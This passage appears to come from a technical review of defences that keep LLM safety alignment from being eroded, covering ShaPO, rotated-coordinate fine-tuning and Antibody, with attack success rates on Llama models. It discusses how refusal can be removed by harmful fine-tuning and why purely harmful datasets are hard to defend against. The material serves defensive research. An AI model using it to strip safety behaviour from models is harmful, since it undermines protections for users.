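During training, ShaPO finds the most damaging small change to the top 1 percent of neurons, then updates the whole model using the gradient computed there. An experiment on Llama-3-8B compared this with other choices of neurons, using four safety benchmarks that differed from the training data. The average attack success rate was 28.8 percent without sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), 28.6 percent with SAM on random neurons, 26.8 percent with SAM on all neurons and 26.3 percent with SAM on the selected ones. Perturbing the selected 1 percent lowered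 the rate about as much as perturbing all neurons, which fits the claim that safety is concentrated in a few neurons, but neither lowered it much.

Yang and colleagues tested unfamiliar prompts and mislabeled training data, not later fine-tuning. But they argue that lower curvature lets a model's weights move farther before the model becomes unsafe, with the tolerated distance proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the largest curvature. ShaPO reduced λ to 6.2, from 9.5 for the best competing method, which by their formula extends the distance by only 23 percent. Low measured curvature also doesn't guarantee that refusal will last, since the extra safety training that Guo's group studied reduced curvature but left refusal easy to remove.

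The steepest directions also need not line up with individual neurons or weights. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, rotate each weight matrix so that its coordinates follow the main directions of the activations on harmful prompts and refusals. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with 10 percent of the rotated coordinates frozen, the average attack success rate was 14.7 percent, compared with 18.4 percent with 50 percent of the original weights frozen and 53.8 percent with none frozen. Adding noise of equal strength to every weight could not reveal this difference between the rotated and original coordinates, because such noise has the same distribution after any rotation.

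*Antibody* (2026) targets harmful fine-tuning itself. During safety training, it penalizes how much a small step could lower the loss on harmful answers. Where that loss is flat, its gradient is small, so a few harmful examples in a customer's data should have little influence next to the useful ones. A purely harmful dataset is harder to defend against because it has no larger gradients to outweigh the harmful ones, and an optimizer such as Adam scales small gradients back up.
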